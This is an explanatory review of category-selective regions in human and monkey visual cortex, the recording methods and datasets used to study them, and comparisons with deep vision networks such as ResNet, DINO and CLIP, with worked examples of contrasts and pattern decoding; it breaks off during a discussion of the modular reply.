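# How the brain represents visual object categories, and how its codes compare with deep networks

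## The visual system, the recordings and the networks

Visual object recognition is the ability to tell what something is, such as a cat, a face or a written word, by looking at it. The same cat casts a different pattern of light on the eye whenever the distance, angle or lighting changes, and two cats of different breeds may share few visible details, yet people recognise both in a fraction of a second. Neuroscientists want to know which parts of the brain carry information about an object's category, and in what form. Many now compare the brain with deep neural networks, computer programs that learn to recognise objects in photographs, because these solve a similar problem and researchers can inspect every step of their computation.

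### From V1 to the medial temporal lobe

When a person looks at a photograph of a cat, signals from the retina pass through a relay in the thalamus, deep in the brain, to primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head. Each V1 neuron responds to one small part of the view, called its receptive field, and responds best to an edge at a particular angle. V1 therefore represents the cat as many short edges in its outline and fur.

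The signals then move forward through areas V2 and V4. *Differences in category information processing between areas TEO and TE* (2025) gives the usual rough division of labour in macaque monkeys: contours in V1, surface properties in V2, colour and shape in V4, and a combination of these in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, which forms the last stages of the object-recognition pathway. Receptive fields grow larger along the way. Some V4 neurons respond to the curvature of an object's boundary, such as the tip of a cat's ear, according to *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* (2026). Within IT cortex, neurons in the rear part (TEO) respond to parts of a face, and those in the front part (TE) respond to whole faces.

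In people, the first cortex that clearly prefers objects is the lateral occipital complex. Researchers define it by a simple comparison: it responds more to pictures of objects than to scrambled versions of them. *Cytoarchitectonical analysis and probabilistic mapping of two extrastriate areas* places it around the inferior occipital gyrus and the rear of the fusiform gyrus, a long fold on the underside of the brain. Further forward lies ventral temporal cortex, the underside of the temporal lobe, which corresponds roughly to the monkey's IT cortex. Here and nearby are the category-selective regions, patches that respond more strongly to one category than to others:

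- The fusiform face area (FFA), on the fusiform gyrus, prefers faces.
- The occipital face area (OFA), further back, also prefers faces.
- The extrastriate body area (EBA), on the outer side of the brain, prefers bodies and body parts.
- The parahippocampal place area (PPA), near the parahippocampal gyrus, prefers scenes such as rooms and landscapes.
- The occipital place area (OPA), towards the back of the brain, also prefers scenes.
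- The visual word form area (VWFA), near the occipitotemporal sulcus and usually on the left, prefers written words.

*Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* (2025) notes that almost everyone has a face, a word and a place region in these positions. No cat region has been established, and a region that responds to a cat could be responding to its face, body or fur. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (2024) describes properties that the regions' names leave out. Face regions also prefer curved shapes, warm colours and living things, and they lie in cortex that represents the centre of gaze. Place regions prefer straight-edged shapes and lie in cortex that represents the periphery. A cat is alive and has a curved shape, and people look straight at it, so a strong response to a cat in a face region has several possible explanations.

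Beyond ventral temporal cortex, the pathway continues into the anterior temporal lobe and the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and amygdala. Many neurons here are highly selective, and some are concept cells, which respond to one person, place or thing across different pictures and often to its name. These regions also support memory for objects. Damage to perirhinal cortex, which borders the hippocampus, impairs object recognition memory in rats and monkeys, as *Brain areas interconnected to ventral pathway circuits* (2024) recounts.

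Some timings fit the idea that information about the cat travels along this route one area at a time. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, recorded from electrodes in 14 patients who viewed 500 photographs. After a picture appeared, the median response began at 138.5 milliseconds in the fusiform gyrus, about 147 to 149 in the hippocampus and 158.5 in the amygdala. In the right fusiform gyrus, 51% of the responsive sites responded most strongly to pictures of animals, including cats and dogs, compared with 25% in the left. The difference between the two sides was especially marked for pictures of people.

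In *Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, Jacques, Jonas and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about the timing, using a much larger sample of 140 patients. They showed six pictures a second, made every fifth one a face, and isolated the part of the signal that rose and fell with the faces. Face-selective activity began at roughly 100 milliseconds in occipital, posterior temporal and anterior temporal cortex, and the regional medians differed by no more than 15 milliseconds under any of four ways of measuring onset. Selectivity did increase towards the front of the brain, with the share of face-selective sites that had no detectable response to other objects rising from 18% in occipital cortex to 51% in the anterior temporal lobe.

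These two results conflict less than they appear to, because Cao and colleagues timed the response to any picture, while Jacques and colleagues timed the extra response to faces. Most of the delays Cao and colleagues found are also about the size of the regional differences that Jacques and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. The order of areas from V1 forward is therefore sound as anatomy and a fair guide to growing selectivity, but a doubtful guide to when the later stages respond.

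### What the recordings measure

Functional MRI measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygenation. Active neurons use more oxygen, and nearby vessels respond by supplying more fresh blood than the neurons need. The scanner records the resulting change in voxels, small blocks of tissue a few millimetres across or less. Each voxel contains a million or so brain cells, according to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* The signal rises 3 to 5 seconds after the activity, according to *Ultrafast Imaging of Physiological Brain Pulsations With Magnetic Resonance Encephalography* (2025), which is long after a person has recognised an object. The method's strength is that one scan covers the whole brain.

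Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, reviewed experiments that recorded both neural activity and the blood response in monkeys. The blood response followed a region's input and local processing more closely than its output, the electrical spikes that neurons send to other areas. It stayed strong in some cases even when spiking had stopped. An active voxel may therefore reflect feedback from elsewhere in the brain. Logothetis also warns against comparing the size of the signal between regions, since it depends on how many neurons take part. This matters for the medial temporal lobe, where a few neurons may carry the information about a cat but barely change the signal.

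More recently, *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) challenged the link between blood and metabolism. The study measured both oxygen use and the BOLD signal in 40 people who did arithmetic or recalled events from their lives. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant signal change, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction. This mismatch was most common in the default mode network, a set of regions that is usually more active at rest. Older studies of sensory cortex found that the signal and oxygen use change together, as expected, and in the new data the regions whose signal rose did use more oxygen on average. The finding therefore casts only limited doubt on maps of what visual cortex responds to. It gives more reason to distrust decreases, because a voxel whose signal falls when the cat appears may not have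 become less active.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the voltages that the brain's electrical currents produce on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic fields that these currents produce outside the head. Both methods track activity millisecond by millisecond but locate it poorly. Different arrangements of active cortex can produce the same pattern at the sensors (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026, *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*), and both methods pick up little signal from deep structures.

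Eickhoff, Hillebrand and colleagues (2026) combined functional MRI with MEG in *Non-invasive mapping of the temporal processing hierarchy in the human visual cortex*. They used functional MRI to find which part of the visual field each point of visual cortex responds to. They then predicted what each visual area would contribute to the MEG signals and tested how well the predictions fitted the recordings at each millisecond. The middle half of V1's contribution fell between 89 and 199 milliseconds, and that of the later visual areas between 151 and 258. The five participants saw bars and circles, so these figures describe early visual processing and do not show when the brain categorises an object.

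Electrodes inside the skull show both where and when neurons are active. Surgeons implant them in patients with severe epilepsy to find the source of the seizures. According to figures cited by Stockart and colleagues, a standard contact picks up activity from 3 to 5 millimetres of cortex, and a microelectrode from 50 to 200 micrometres. A microelectrode can therefore isolate a single cell. *Single-cell selectivity and functional architecture of human lateral occipital complex* (2019) notes that a larger contact pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons and cannot register individual spikes.

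Intracranial recordings in patients cover the brain unevenly. Surgeons choose the sites for clinical reasons and often place few electrodes in occipital cortex, and seizures may have altered the brains being recorded. Jacques and colleagues found face-selective sites in the anterior temporal lobe of 75 patients and in the occipital lobe of only 25. In monkeys, the experimenter can choose the site and record many more trials, usually from about two animals with long training on the task.

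### Two image collections

In older experiments, people viewed a few dozen pictures from a handful of categories. Much of the data for comparing brains with networks now comes from two public datasets in which very few people viewed thousands of pictures.

*A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (Allen, St-Yves and colleagues) describes the Natural Scenes Dataset. Eight people, picked from 14 for the quality of their scans, each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes in 30 to 40 sessions over a year. For every picture they reported whether they had seen it before, which kept them attentive. The scanner had a 7-Tesla magnet, more than twice the strength of the usual research machine, and recorded activity in voxels 1.8 millimetres wide every 1.6 seconds. Even so, only about 36% of the variation in a typical visual-cortex voxel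 came from the picture rather than noise. That share sets the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach.

The plan was to show each picture three times, with 1,000 pictures shared by all participants. Four of the eight participants did not finish all 40 sessions, so only 515 of the shared pictures were seen three times by everyone (*High-level visual representations in the human brain*, 2025). Analyses that compare participants often use this smaller set. The pictures are also all natural photographs of one broad kind. In *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, Kay, Cichy and colleagues (2026) argue that doing well on such pictures is not a strict test of whether a model can handle other kinds, and they offer a companion set of artificial images to test this.

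*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) draws on 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, chosen to represent the things that American English has names for. Three people viewed 8,740 of the pictures, covering 720 kinds of object, during functional MRI. Four others viewed 22,448 pictures, covering all 1,854 kinds, during MEG. Online, 12,340 participants made 4.7 million judgements, each time picking the odd one out of three objects. The team used these choices to derive 66 dimensions, such as how animal-like or colourful a thing is, and gave every object a value on each.

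The breadth of THINGS comes with somewhat less precise measurements. *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli* (2025) reports that the scans came from an ordinary 3-Tesla machine and that participants saw most pictures once, for half a second. Only 100 test pictures were shown 12 times. THINGS offers a better spread of comparisons for a question about cats versus other animals, but the Natural Scenes Dataset has better measurements of the fine response pattern to a particular photograph. Both are of little use for studying how people differ, because the Natural Scenes Dataset has eight participants and THINGS scanned only three.

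### How a deep vision network works

A deep neural network is a chain of simple calculations arranged in layers. Wardle and Baker (2020), in *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain*, reserve the word "deep" for networks with several layers between input and output. The input is the picture as numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers in all. Each unit in the next layer multiplies some of these by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule. A common one is

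activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where the x's are the unit's inputs, the w's its weights and b a constant. The following layer does the same with these activations, and so on up the chain.

In a convolutional network, each unit in the early layers responds to a small patch of the image, and units with the same weights repeat across all the patches. This design deliberately resembles receptive fields in V1. A vision transformer, the other common design, divides the image into square tiles and uses information from all of them to process each one. In both designs, each unit produces one activation for a given image, so every layer represents the image as a list of numbers. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network that many brain studies use, the last layer before the output produces 2,048 numbers.

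Researchers compare these lists with brain activity. An encoding model predicts the response of a voxel or an electrode from the lists, and representational similarity analysis tests whether pictures with similar lists also produce similar brain activity.

The weights begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them to reduce an error score called the loss. Networks of the same design can train on different losses. The oldest method uses photographs that people have labeled by category, with 1,000 categories in the standard ImageNet collection. The network outputs a probability for each category, and the loss for one picture is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. Several of the 1,000 labels are kinds of domestic cat, so the programmers have built the category "cat" into the training goal.

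Self-supervised training uses no labels. In DINO, which Facebook's AI researchers released in 2021, two copies of a network receive different crops of the same photograph, such as a whole cat and just its head. Training adjusts the weights of one copy, the student, until its output matches that of the other, the teacher, whose weights are a slow running average of the student's. The loss is −Σ tₖ log sₖ, where tₖ and sₖ are the teacher's and the student's values for output k. The outputs are not assigned to named categories, so if pictures of cats end up close together in such a network, labels are not the cause. Human categories may still have influenced the grouping, because the original DINO trained on ImageNet, whose makers had collected the photographs category by category.

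CLIP, which OpenAI released the same year, learned from 400 million images with their captions. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the text. For a batch of pairs, the loss for image i is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ],

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and caption j, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates close matches. A matching term runs from captions to images. The loss falls as each image moves towards its own caption and away from the rest. Captions bring in what people choose to say about cats, including much that no photograph shows, and this makes CLIP useful for asking whether language shapes a visual code. A comparison between CLIP and DINO is seldom clean, however, because the two also differ in the number and kind of images they trained on.

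### What it means to store a category

A sentence such as "the fusiform gyrus stores the category of faces" can contain three separate claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The weakest sense in which a brain region represents a category is that the category can be read out from its activity. Given only recordings from that region, an analyst can tell whether the person saw a cat or a dog, which is called decoding. Successful decoding is limited evidence, because everything a person learns from looking at a photograph has passed through the retina. A powerful enough method could in principle recover the cat from retinal activity, though nobody thinks the retina identifies cats. Researchers therefore usually use simple decoders, such as a weighted sum of responses, which another neuron could plausibly compute. Even then, as *Recent advances in functional neuroimaging analysis for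 cognitive neuroscience* (2018) observes, what activity represents about the world is a separate question from what it represents to other brain regions.

A stronger claim is that the brain uses the information there, meaning that the activity helps the person see a cat, name it or reach out to stroke it. Logothetis asks whether activation means that an area is "truly involved in the task at hand". Recordings alone rarely settle this question. The better test is to change the activity and see whether perception or behaviour changes too. In monkeys, electrical stimulation of area TE disrupts categorisation, according to *Enhanced neural plasticity in monkey TE compared to TEO during learning* (2025).

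The strongest claim is that lasting knowledge depends on the tissue. A person knows what cats look like even while asleep or thinking about something else, so this knowledge presumably lies in the connections between neurons, which none of the recording methods above can measure. The evidence has to come from what is lost when tissue is damaged or removed, and it is hard to interpret. The same 2025 paper describes an earlier experiment in which researchers removed TE, TEO or both from both sides of the brain in monkeys. Removing either area alone impaired categorisation only mildly, but removing both caused a severe and long-lasting deficit. TEO may have taken over TE's work when only TE was removed, so the mild deficit does not show that the brain makes no use of TE. The severe deficit could mean that the knowledge was in the missing tissue, or that the surgery cut the route by which a picture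 reaches knowledge held elsewhere. Damage to V1 can similarly leave a person unable to see a cat but still able to describe one.

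## Comparing responses to different categories

Researchers found most of the well-known category-selective regions with a simple comparison called a contrast. They show people pictures of one category, such as faces, and pictures of other things. They then subtract the average response to one set from the average response to the other and mark the voxels where the difference is reliable.

### From pictures to a marked region

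*Distinct response properties between the FFA to faces and the PPA* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a typical block design to locate the face and scene areas. In the scanner, participants saw blocks of 16 faces alternating with blocks of 16 houses. Each picture appeared for half a second, followed by a half-second gap, so a block lasted 16 seconds. After each block came 16 seconds of rest. Participants pressed a button whenever a picture repeated, which kept them looking. The slow blood responses to 16 faces in a row add up to one large rise that is easy to measure.

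The analyst then takes each voxel separately. If the voxel responded only to faces, its signal should rise a few seconds after each face block begins and fall a few seconds after it ends. Call that expected curve f(t), and the matching curve for houses h(t). A computer finds the weights that best reproduce the recorded signal:

signal(t) = β_face · f(t) + β_house · h(t) + baseline + noise

Each β estimates how strongly the voxel responded to one kind of picture, and the contrast is β_face − β_house. Dividing the contrast by its standard error gives a t value, which measures the difference relative to the noise. The analyst marks every voxel whose t value passes a threshold, which has to be strict because a scan contains so many voxels. If 40,000 voxels each had a one in 1,000 chance of passing by luck, about 40 would pass even in a brain that responded equally to faces and houses.

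After marking a region, careful researchers measure its responses again with new data. Voxels chosen for their strong response to faces will include some in which noise happened to favour faces, so reusing the same data to measure the preference would exaggerate it. Li and colleagues used one set of pictures to find the regions and another to test them.

Subtracting the response to one category from the response to another removes the effects of whatever the two conditions share, such as the effort of watching for repeats, but keeps the effects of everything that differs between them, including the curved edges that face regions also prefer and the straight edges that place regions also prefer.

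### Faces, scenes, bodies and words

Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, scanned 15 people and found that 12 had an area in the fusiform gyrus that was significantly more active for faces than for common objects. They located this area in each person separately, because its exact position varies, and then ran further comparisons within it. The area responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, and more to faces than to houses or hands. Hands are also human and familiar, so a general response to people could not easily explain its stronger response to faces than to hands.

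Researchers described the scene area next, in 1998. It responded strongly to scenes, weakly to single objects and not at all to faces. The most informative test compared furnished rooms with their separate parts. Empty rooms produced as strong a response as the same rooms furnished, and more than twice the response to the furniture alone on a blank background. Rearranging the surfaces of a scene so that they no longer enclosed a coherent space reduced the response. The response therefore depends largely on the layout of the space, with little contribution from the objects in it. Of the founding experiments, this one went furthest in testing which property of a category a region responds to.

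Paul Downing, Nancy Kanwisher and two colleagues reported the extrastriate body area in 2001. According to MIT News, it responded strongly to single body parts, such as feet and elbows, and to whole people in photographs, silhouettes and stick figures. It responded much less to stick figures whose parts had been rearranged into a non-human shape. Stick figures have no skin, clothes or shading, so those features cannot explain the region's response. Mammals produced a moderate response, and human faces produced no stronger a response than inanimate objects did.

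The evidence for the word area comes from a different kind of experiment. In *The visual word form area*, Cohen, Dehaene and colleagues (2000) tested five healthy people and two patients with damage to the back of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. They flashed common nouns for 200 milliseconds to the left or right of where participants were looking. Signals from each side of the visual field first reach the opposite half of the brain, so those from a word on the left must cross over to reach the left hemisphere. In the healthy group, a spot in the middle of the left fusiform gyrus responded to words on either side, clearly in four people and faintly in the fifth. In the patients, only words on the right activated it, and one could not read aloud any word on the left. Scalp recordings from the healthy group showed a matching electrical response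 on the left side 180 to 200 milliseconds after the word appeared.

This ties the region to reading more closely than a plain contrast would. But it is weak evidence that the region prefers words to other things, because the functional MRI contrast compared words with a small fixation cross, and almost any picture might have produced a stronger response than the cross. Cohen and colleagues compared words with strings of consonants only in the scalp recordings and the behavioural tests. Later scans used a better comparison, checkerboards. Letters activated both the left region and its mirror image on the right more than fixation did, but only the left region responded more to strings of letters than to checkerboards.

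### The case for specialised modules

Kanwisher and colleagues described the face area as a module, a piece of cortex specialised for one kind of input. On this view, recognising a cat's face and reading the word "cat" depend on different pieces of cortex. If so, a region should prefer its category whatever researchers compare that category with and however they depict it.

The first prediction has held up well. In *Domain specificity in visual cortex*, Downing, Chan and colleagues (2006) scanned 12 people as they viewed scenes and 19 categories of object. The face, scene and body areas each responded more to their expected category than to any other, which is a much stricter test than a comparison with one hand-picked alternative. Such a survey can still reveal preferences only for categories that researchers thought to include. Researchers later reported responses to food by looking for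 recurring patterns without fixing the categories first.

For the second prediction, Tong (2000) showed people human faces, cat faces and cartoon faces. The face area responded equally to all three, although their image properties differ greatly. Covering the eyes of a human face did not weaken the response, so the eyes alone cannot account for it. The area seems to respond to faces as a broad class.

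Li and colleagues tested the face and scene areas in the same 12 people, after excluding 5 others who moved too much during scanning. They cut the pictures' contrast (the difference between light and dark) to a tenth, and in some conditions they superimposed a face and a house. The face area stayed selective throughout, but the scene area's response changed with contrast and when a face was added. Either the modular description fits faces better than scenes, or a photograph of a house is a poor example of what the scene area responds to. The 1998 results on room layout make the second explanation plausible.

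Even a robust preference for faces does not show why a region responds most to them, because faces are also what most people have the most practice telling apart. *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* (2023) traces a long dispute between face specificity and perceptual expertise. On the expertise account, the face area handles fine distinctions within any class of things a person knows well. Studies of bird experts and car experts support this account. Within each group, people's skill at telling birds or cars apart predicted the right face area's relative response to the two. Greebles, invented creatures that people learn to recognise in the laboratory, were meant to give a cleaner test, but they may look like faces. Birds pose a similar problem because they have faces. Cars are better evidence for the expertise account, although an effect of skill is compatible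 with a region that still responds most to faces.

The word "module" also implies more uniformity among a region's neurons than voxel measurements can show. Li and colleagues cite monkey recordings in which 29% to 97% of the neurons in a category-selective region preferred its category. A peak in the map also doesn't show whether the weaker responses around it carry category information too, as James Haxby and colleagues argued in 2001.

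### Category or accompanying feature

Whether a brain region appears selective for a category can depend on what the category is compared with. In *Face-Specific Processing in the Human Fusiform Gyrus*, McCarthy, Puce and colleagues (1997) found that the fusiform gyrus responded on both sides of the brain to flowers shown among meaningless non-objects, but did not respond to flowers shown among ordinary objects. The first comparison alone could have suggested that the region was specialized for flowers. Faces shown among ordinary objects still produced a specific response in a small region of the right fusiform gyrus.

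Adding more categories does not remove the problem, because members of a category tend to share visual features. Animals are mostly curved and tools mostly long and thin, so a contrast between cats and hammers could mark voxels that respond to shape, or to backgrounds such as the sofas and lawns behind the cats. Earlier work supports this objection. It found that curved and straight contours are enough to separate pictures of animals from pictures of man-made objects, even when the pictures are too distorted to recognise, and that simple image statistics predict much of the response pattern in this part of cortex.

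He, Hung and Cheung (2020), in *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency*, addressed the objection by varying category and shape independently. They used 16 animals and 16 tools, with 16 pictures of each. Half of each group was round and half was elongated. The round tools included a steering wheel and a coil of rope. They also filtered the pictures to keep either coarse shading (low spatial frequencies) or fine detail (high spatial frequencies).

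To check the match, they computed a description of each picture called its gist. A bank of filters measures the amount of edge at eight orientations and four scales in each cell of a four-by-four grid, giving 8 × 4 × 16 = 512 numbers per picture. The difference between two pictures is the squared distance between their lists of numbers. By this measure, a squirrel differed from a steering wheel about as much as it differed from a turtle, while pictures of round objects differed clearly from pictures of elongated ones.

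Twenty people viewed the pictures during functional MRI, and the researchers used a separate set of ordinary animal and tool pictures to locate the regions to test. All four animal regions still responded more to animals, and both tool regions still responded more to tools. Shape had no significant overall effect in the animal regions and small, opposite effects in the two tool regions. The tool region in the left fusiform gyrus responded more to round pictures, the opposite of what a preference for long, thin things would produce. Another 20 people, who judged the size of each object instead of watching for repeats, showed the same preferences.

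Roundness and coarse image layout therefore cannot explain these regions' preference, but other visual features might. The gist description records where edges fall, but not whether they form an eye, a paw or a patch of fur. Testing the role of texture in particular requires pictures that separate it from shape. The participants also recognised what they saw, so the groups of pictures differed in meaning as well as in any remaining visual features. He and colleagues conclude that categorisation or interpretation probably shapes the response in addition to visual features, and their data support this cautious claim. They defined the tool regions only by comparison with animals, so those regions might respond just as strongly to chairs.

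Whether responses reflect an object's category or the format of its picture may also depend on the part of cortex. Yao and Grill-Spector (2026), in *Dissociable representations of object category and stimulus format*, showed nine adults faces, words, hands, manipulable objects and places, each as photographs, line drawings and emojis. Response patterns grouped mainly by category in the outer (lateral) part of ventral temporal cortex, where a drawn hand produced a pattern similar to that of a photographed hand, and mainly by format in the inner (medial) part. The face area lies in the outer part and the scene area in the inner part, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that the scene area is more sensitive to how a picture looks.

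### Removing the concept from the picture

He and colleagues needed a new experiment to rule out two features for one pair of categories. Repeating that in the scanner for hundreds of concepts would be impractical. In *From Activation to Specificity*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) automated the procedure with a system called BrainTRACE, which uses AI models to make the comparison pictures and an encoding model to predict how the brain would respond to them. They ran it on 260 concepts listed by a language model, from human faces to surfing.

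For each concept the system builds three sets of pictures:

- Positives show the concept. A language model writes varied descriptions and an image generator draws them, 200 for choosing voxels and 100 more for testing the choice.
- Related negatives show things that tend to accompany the concept or resemble it. The language model proposes ten of these and writes ten descriptions of each. A second model, which can inspect images, discards any picture in which the concept has slipped in, leaving 80 to 100.
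- Edits are altered copies of the positives. The system takes 50 of the pictures for choosing voxels and 20 for testing, tries up to ten ways of removing or replacing the concept in each, and leaves the rest of the picture as it was where possible. Some 400 to 500 edits survive the checks.

The encoding model then predicts each voxel's response to every picture. It learned to do this from the Natural Scenes Dataset, and the team kept only voxels where its predictions correlated at 0.2 or better with real responses to pictures it had not seen. Responses are in standard deviations, with zero as the voxel's own average. Writing a(x) for a voxel's response to picture x, the scores are:

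S_pos = average of a(x) over the positives

S_neg = S_pos − average of a(x) over the ten related negatives with the strongest response

S_edit = average over positives of [a(positive) − strongest a(x) among its own edits]

S_spec = ½ (S_neg + S_edit)

S_pos is the ordinary activation score. S_spec, the specificity score, is above zero only if the response to the concept exceeds the responses to its closest competitors when the two comparisons are combined. For a whole region, the system averages the response across the region's voxels and computes the same scores.

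A region can respond strongly to a category without being specific to it. MindSimulator, an earlier method that ranks voxels by their predicted response to pictures of a concept, reported a surfing region. BrainTRACE compares pictures of people surfing with related pictures, such as a beach, a wave or a man fishing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region's average response to surfing is 1.5. If its ten strongest responses to the related pictures average 1.8, S_neg is −0.3. If the strongest responses to edited versions of each surfing picture average 1.4, S_edit is 0.1, and S_spec is −0.1. The actual surfing region was not specific to surfing, since its predicted responses to the alternatives were about as high as those to surfing. Golbari and colleagues suggest that it responds to water, people or body posture.

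Text passed the test. When the edits replaced the writing on a sign with shapes or paint but kept the sign and its surroundings, the predicted response fell sharply. The edited and original images are much more closely matched than words and a fixation cross.

In the first participant, 73.4% of the regions that MindSimulator chose for the 260 concepts had a specificity score below zero, and Golbari and colleagues count these as false positives. Choosing voxels by specificity, and reporting no region when the score was negative on the first set of pictures, cut false positives to 23% of concepts and raised the share of concepts with a region that passed from 26.6% to 38.7%. The system must have reported no region for the remaining 38% or so, which means that about 37% of the regions it did report still failed on the new pictures. Many of the failures involved broad properties such as sky or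 reflections, which the image generator often left in pictures that were supposed to lack them.

A region with a real but modest preference for surfing could be counted as a false positive here, because the score compares its average response to surfing with its ten strongest responses to related pictures. Strong responses to a few pictures of waves could be enough to make it fail. The improvement also follows partly from the method, since BrainTRACE selects voxels using the same kind of score that is later used to evaluate them, although the evaluation uses new pictures.

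All of these percentages come from predicted responses to generated pictures. Nobody in the experiment saw an edited picture in a scanner, so every result on edits is a prediction too. For measured responses, Golbari and colleagues searched the Natural Scenes Dataset for photographs that happened to show each concept or one of its related negatives. They used the four participants who had completed every session, and averaged over the 50 concepts on which each method did best:

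| How the voxels were chosen | S_neg, predicted responses | S_neg, measured responses |
|---|---|---|
| MindSimulator | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| MindSimulator with unsuitable pictures removed | −0.26 | 0.41 |
| BrainTRACE without measured specificity | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| BrainTRACE, full version | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The older method's regions scored below zero on predicted responses but above zero on measured ones, perhaps because the measured dataset contains few close alternatives for many concepts, which makes the test easier. The full version of BrainTRACE scored highest on measured responses, but it had used some of them to choose its voxels. Without using them, it scored 0.45, barely above the 0.41 that MindSimulator reached after a model removed pictures that did not show the concept. Choosing voxels by predicted specificity alone therefore added little to their specificity in the measured data.

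A significance test supports the same conclusion. For 260 pairings of a concept with a participant, Golbari and colleagues tested whether a region scored higher for its own concept than for unrelated ones. On related negatives, 173 pairings passed with predicted responses and 47 with measured ones. About 13 would pass by chance, so the 47 include real effects. Many of the others may have failed because too few photographs showed the concept, since some concepts appear in nearly 200 of the measured photographs and others in very few.

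The method agrees better with measured data on the familiar categories. Of the 100 voxels with the highest specificity for each category, 99% fell inside the known regions for bodies and for words, 90% inside those for faces and 74% inside those for places. Voxels specific to animal faces also lay within the known face areas, consistent with the response to cat faces that Tong had measured. The maps for finer concepts such as hands, logos or tools are better treated as hypotheses to test in a scanning experiment. The encoding model learned from ordinary photographs, in which surfers and waves appear together, so its predictions are least reliable for images such as a surfing picture without the surfer, which the test depends on most.

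## Reading categories from patterns of activity

A contrast tests each voxel separately and keeps only those that clearly prefer one category, which leaves out much of the activity a picture evokes. Pattern decoding uses many voxels together, including those that respond weakly or to several categories. It tests whether the whole set of responses differs between a cat and a shoe, even if no voxel responds strongly to either.

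### Decoding with three voxels

Suppose three voxels respond to a face with strengths of 5, 1 and 3. In the next run of the scan, one picture produces the pattern (4, 1, 2) and another produces (1, 4, 3). One of them is a face and the other a house. To find the face, the analyst correlates each new pattern with the first one:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the responses of voxel i in the two patterns, and ā and b̄ are the patterns' averages. The first face pattern averages 3, so its voxels deviate from the average by 2, −2 and 0. The pattern (4, 1, 2) averages 2.33, with deviations of 1.67, −1.33 and −0.33. Multiplying the two patterns' deviations at each voxel and adding the products gives 6, and dividing by √(8 × 4.67) gives a correlation of 0.98. The pattern (1, 4, 3) has the opposite deviations, so its correlation is −0.98. The analyst therefore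 correctly picks (4, 1, 2) as the face.

The average response would not have been enough to tell the faces from the house, because the house's average of 2.67 falls between the first face's 3 and the second face's 2.33.

Many studies instead use a linear classifier, which finds a weight for each voxel and adds up the weighted responses. Weights of 1, −1 and 0 give totals of 4 and 3 for the two faces and −3 for the house, so a positive total means a face. With thousands of voxels and few pictures, some set of weights will always separate the training examples, so a classifier should be judged only by its accuracy on new data.

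### Decoding without the strongest responses

In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) used correlations like these to test whether information about a category extends beyond the voxels that respond most to it. Six people viewed faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled images. Each of the 12 runs contained one 24-second block per category. They watched for repeats, which often showed the same face or object from another angle.

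The researchers kept the voxels in ventral temporal cortex whose responses differed between categories and subtracted each voxel's average response across all categories. They estimated one set of patterns from the even-numbered runs and another from the odd-numbered runs. A comparison between chairs and shoes counted as correct if the chair pattern from one half correlated better with the other half's chair pattern than with its shoe pattern.

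These comparisons were correct 96% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On a harder test, where the right category had to rank above all seven others, accuracy was 83%, and guessing would give 12.5%.

Haxby and colleagues then removed every voxel that had responded most strongly to either of the two categories in a comparison, in either half of the data. Accuracy barely fell. They also ran the opposite test, using only the voxels that responded most to a single category:

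| Voxels used | Volume (cm³) | All categories | Faces | Houses | Cats | Shoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All object-selective voxels | 22.9 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 92% |
| Without voxels preferring either category | 15.4 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| Only voxels preferring faces | 3.1 | 83% | 94% | 99% | 76% | 70% |
| Only voxels preferring houses | 9.6 | 93% | 100% | 100% | 88% | 96% |

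Functional MRI blurs activity, so a voxel just outside a face region may pick up some of that region's signal. The researchers therefore also removed all the neighbours of the excluded voxels. This left fewer than half of the voxels, but accuracy was still 92%.

The decoder might also have relied on the brightness of the photographs. To check, the team went back to an earlier experiment with photographs and line drawings of faces, houses and chairs. Patterns for the drawings identified the category of the photographs, and the reverse, in 96% of comparisons, even without the voxels that preferred either of the categories being compared. That rules out brightness and photographic texture but not shape, because a drawing of a house keeps the outline of the house.

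Haxby and colleagues concluded that representations of objects are distributed and overlapping. They compared the code to colour vision, where the exact shade of red depends partly on weak responses in the neurons that signal yellow and blue. On this account, the representation of a cat includes the moderate activity it causes in a face region and the low activity it causes in a place region. This would also explain how a limited area of cortex can represent an almost unlimited number of categories, which a short list of specialised regions does not explain.

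### The modular reply

Defenders of specialised modules can accept all these numbers and still reject the conclusion, because a decoder can use a weak response that the rest of the brain ignores. For example, a voxel in a face region might respond slightly more to bottles than to shoes because bottles are rounder, and a decoder could use that difference even if no other brain area did.

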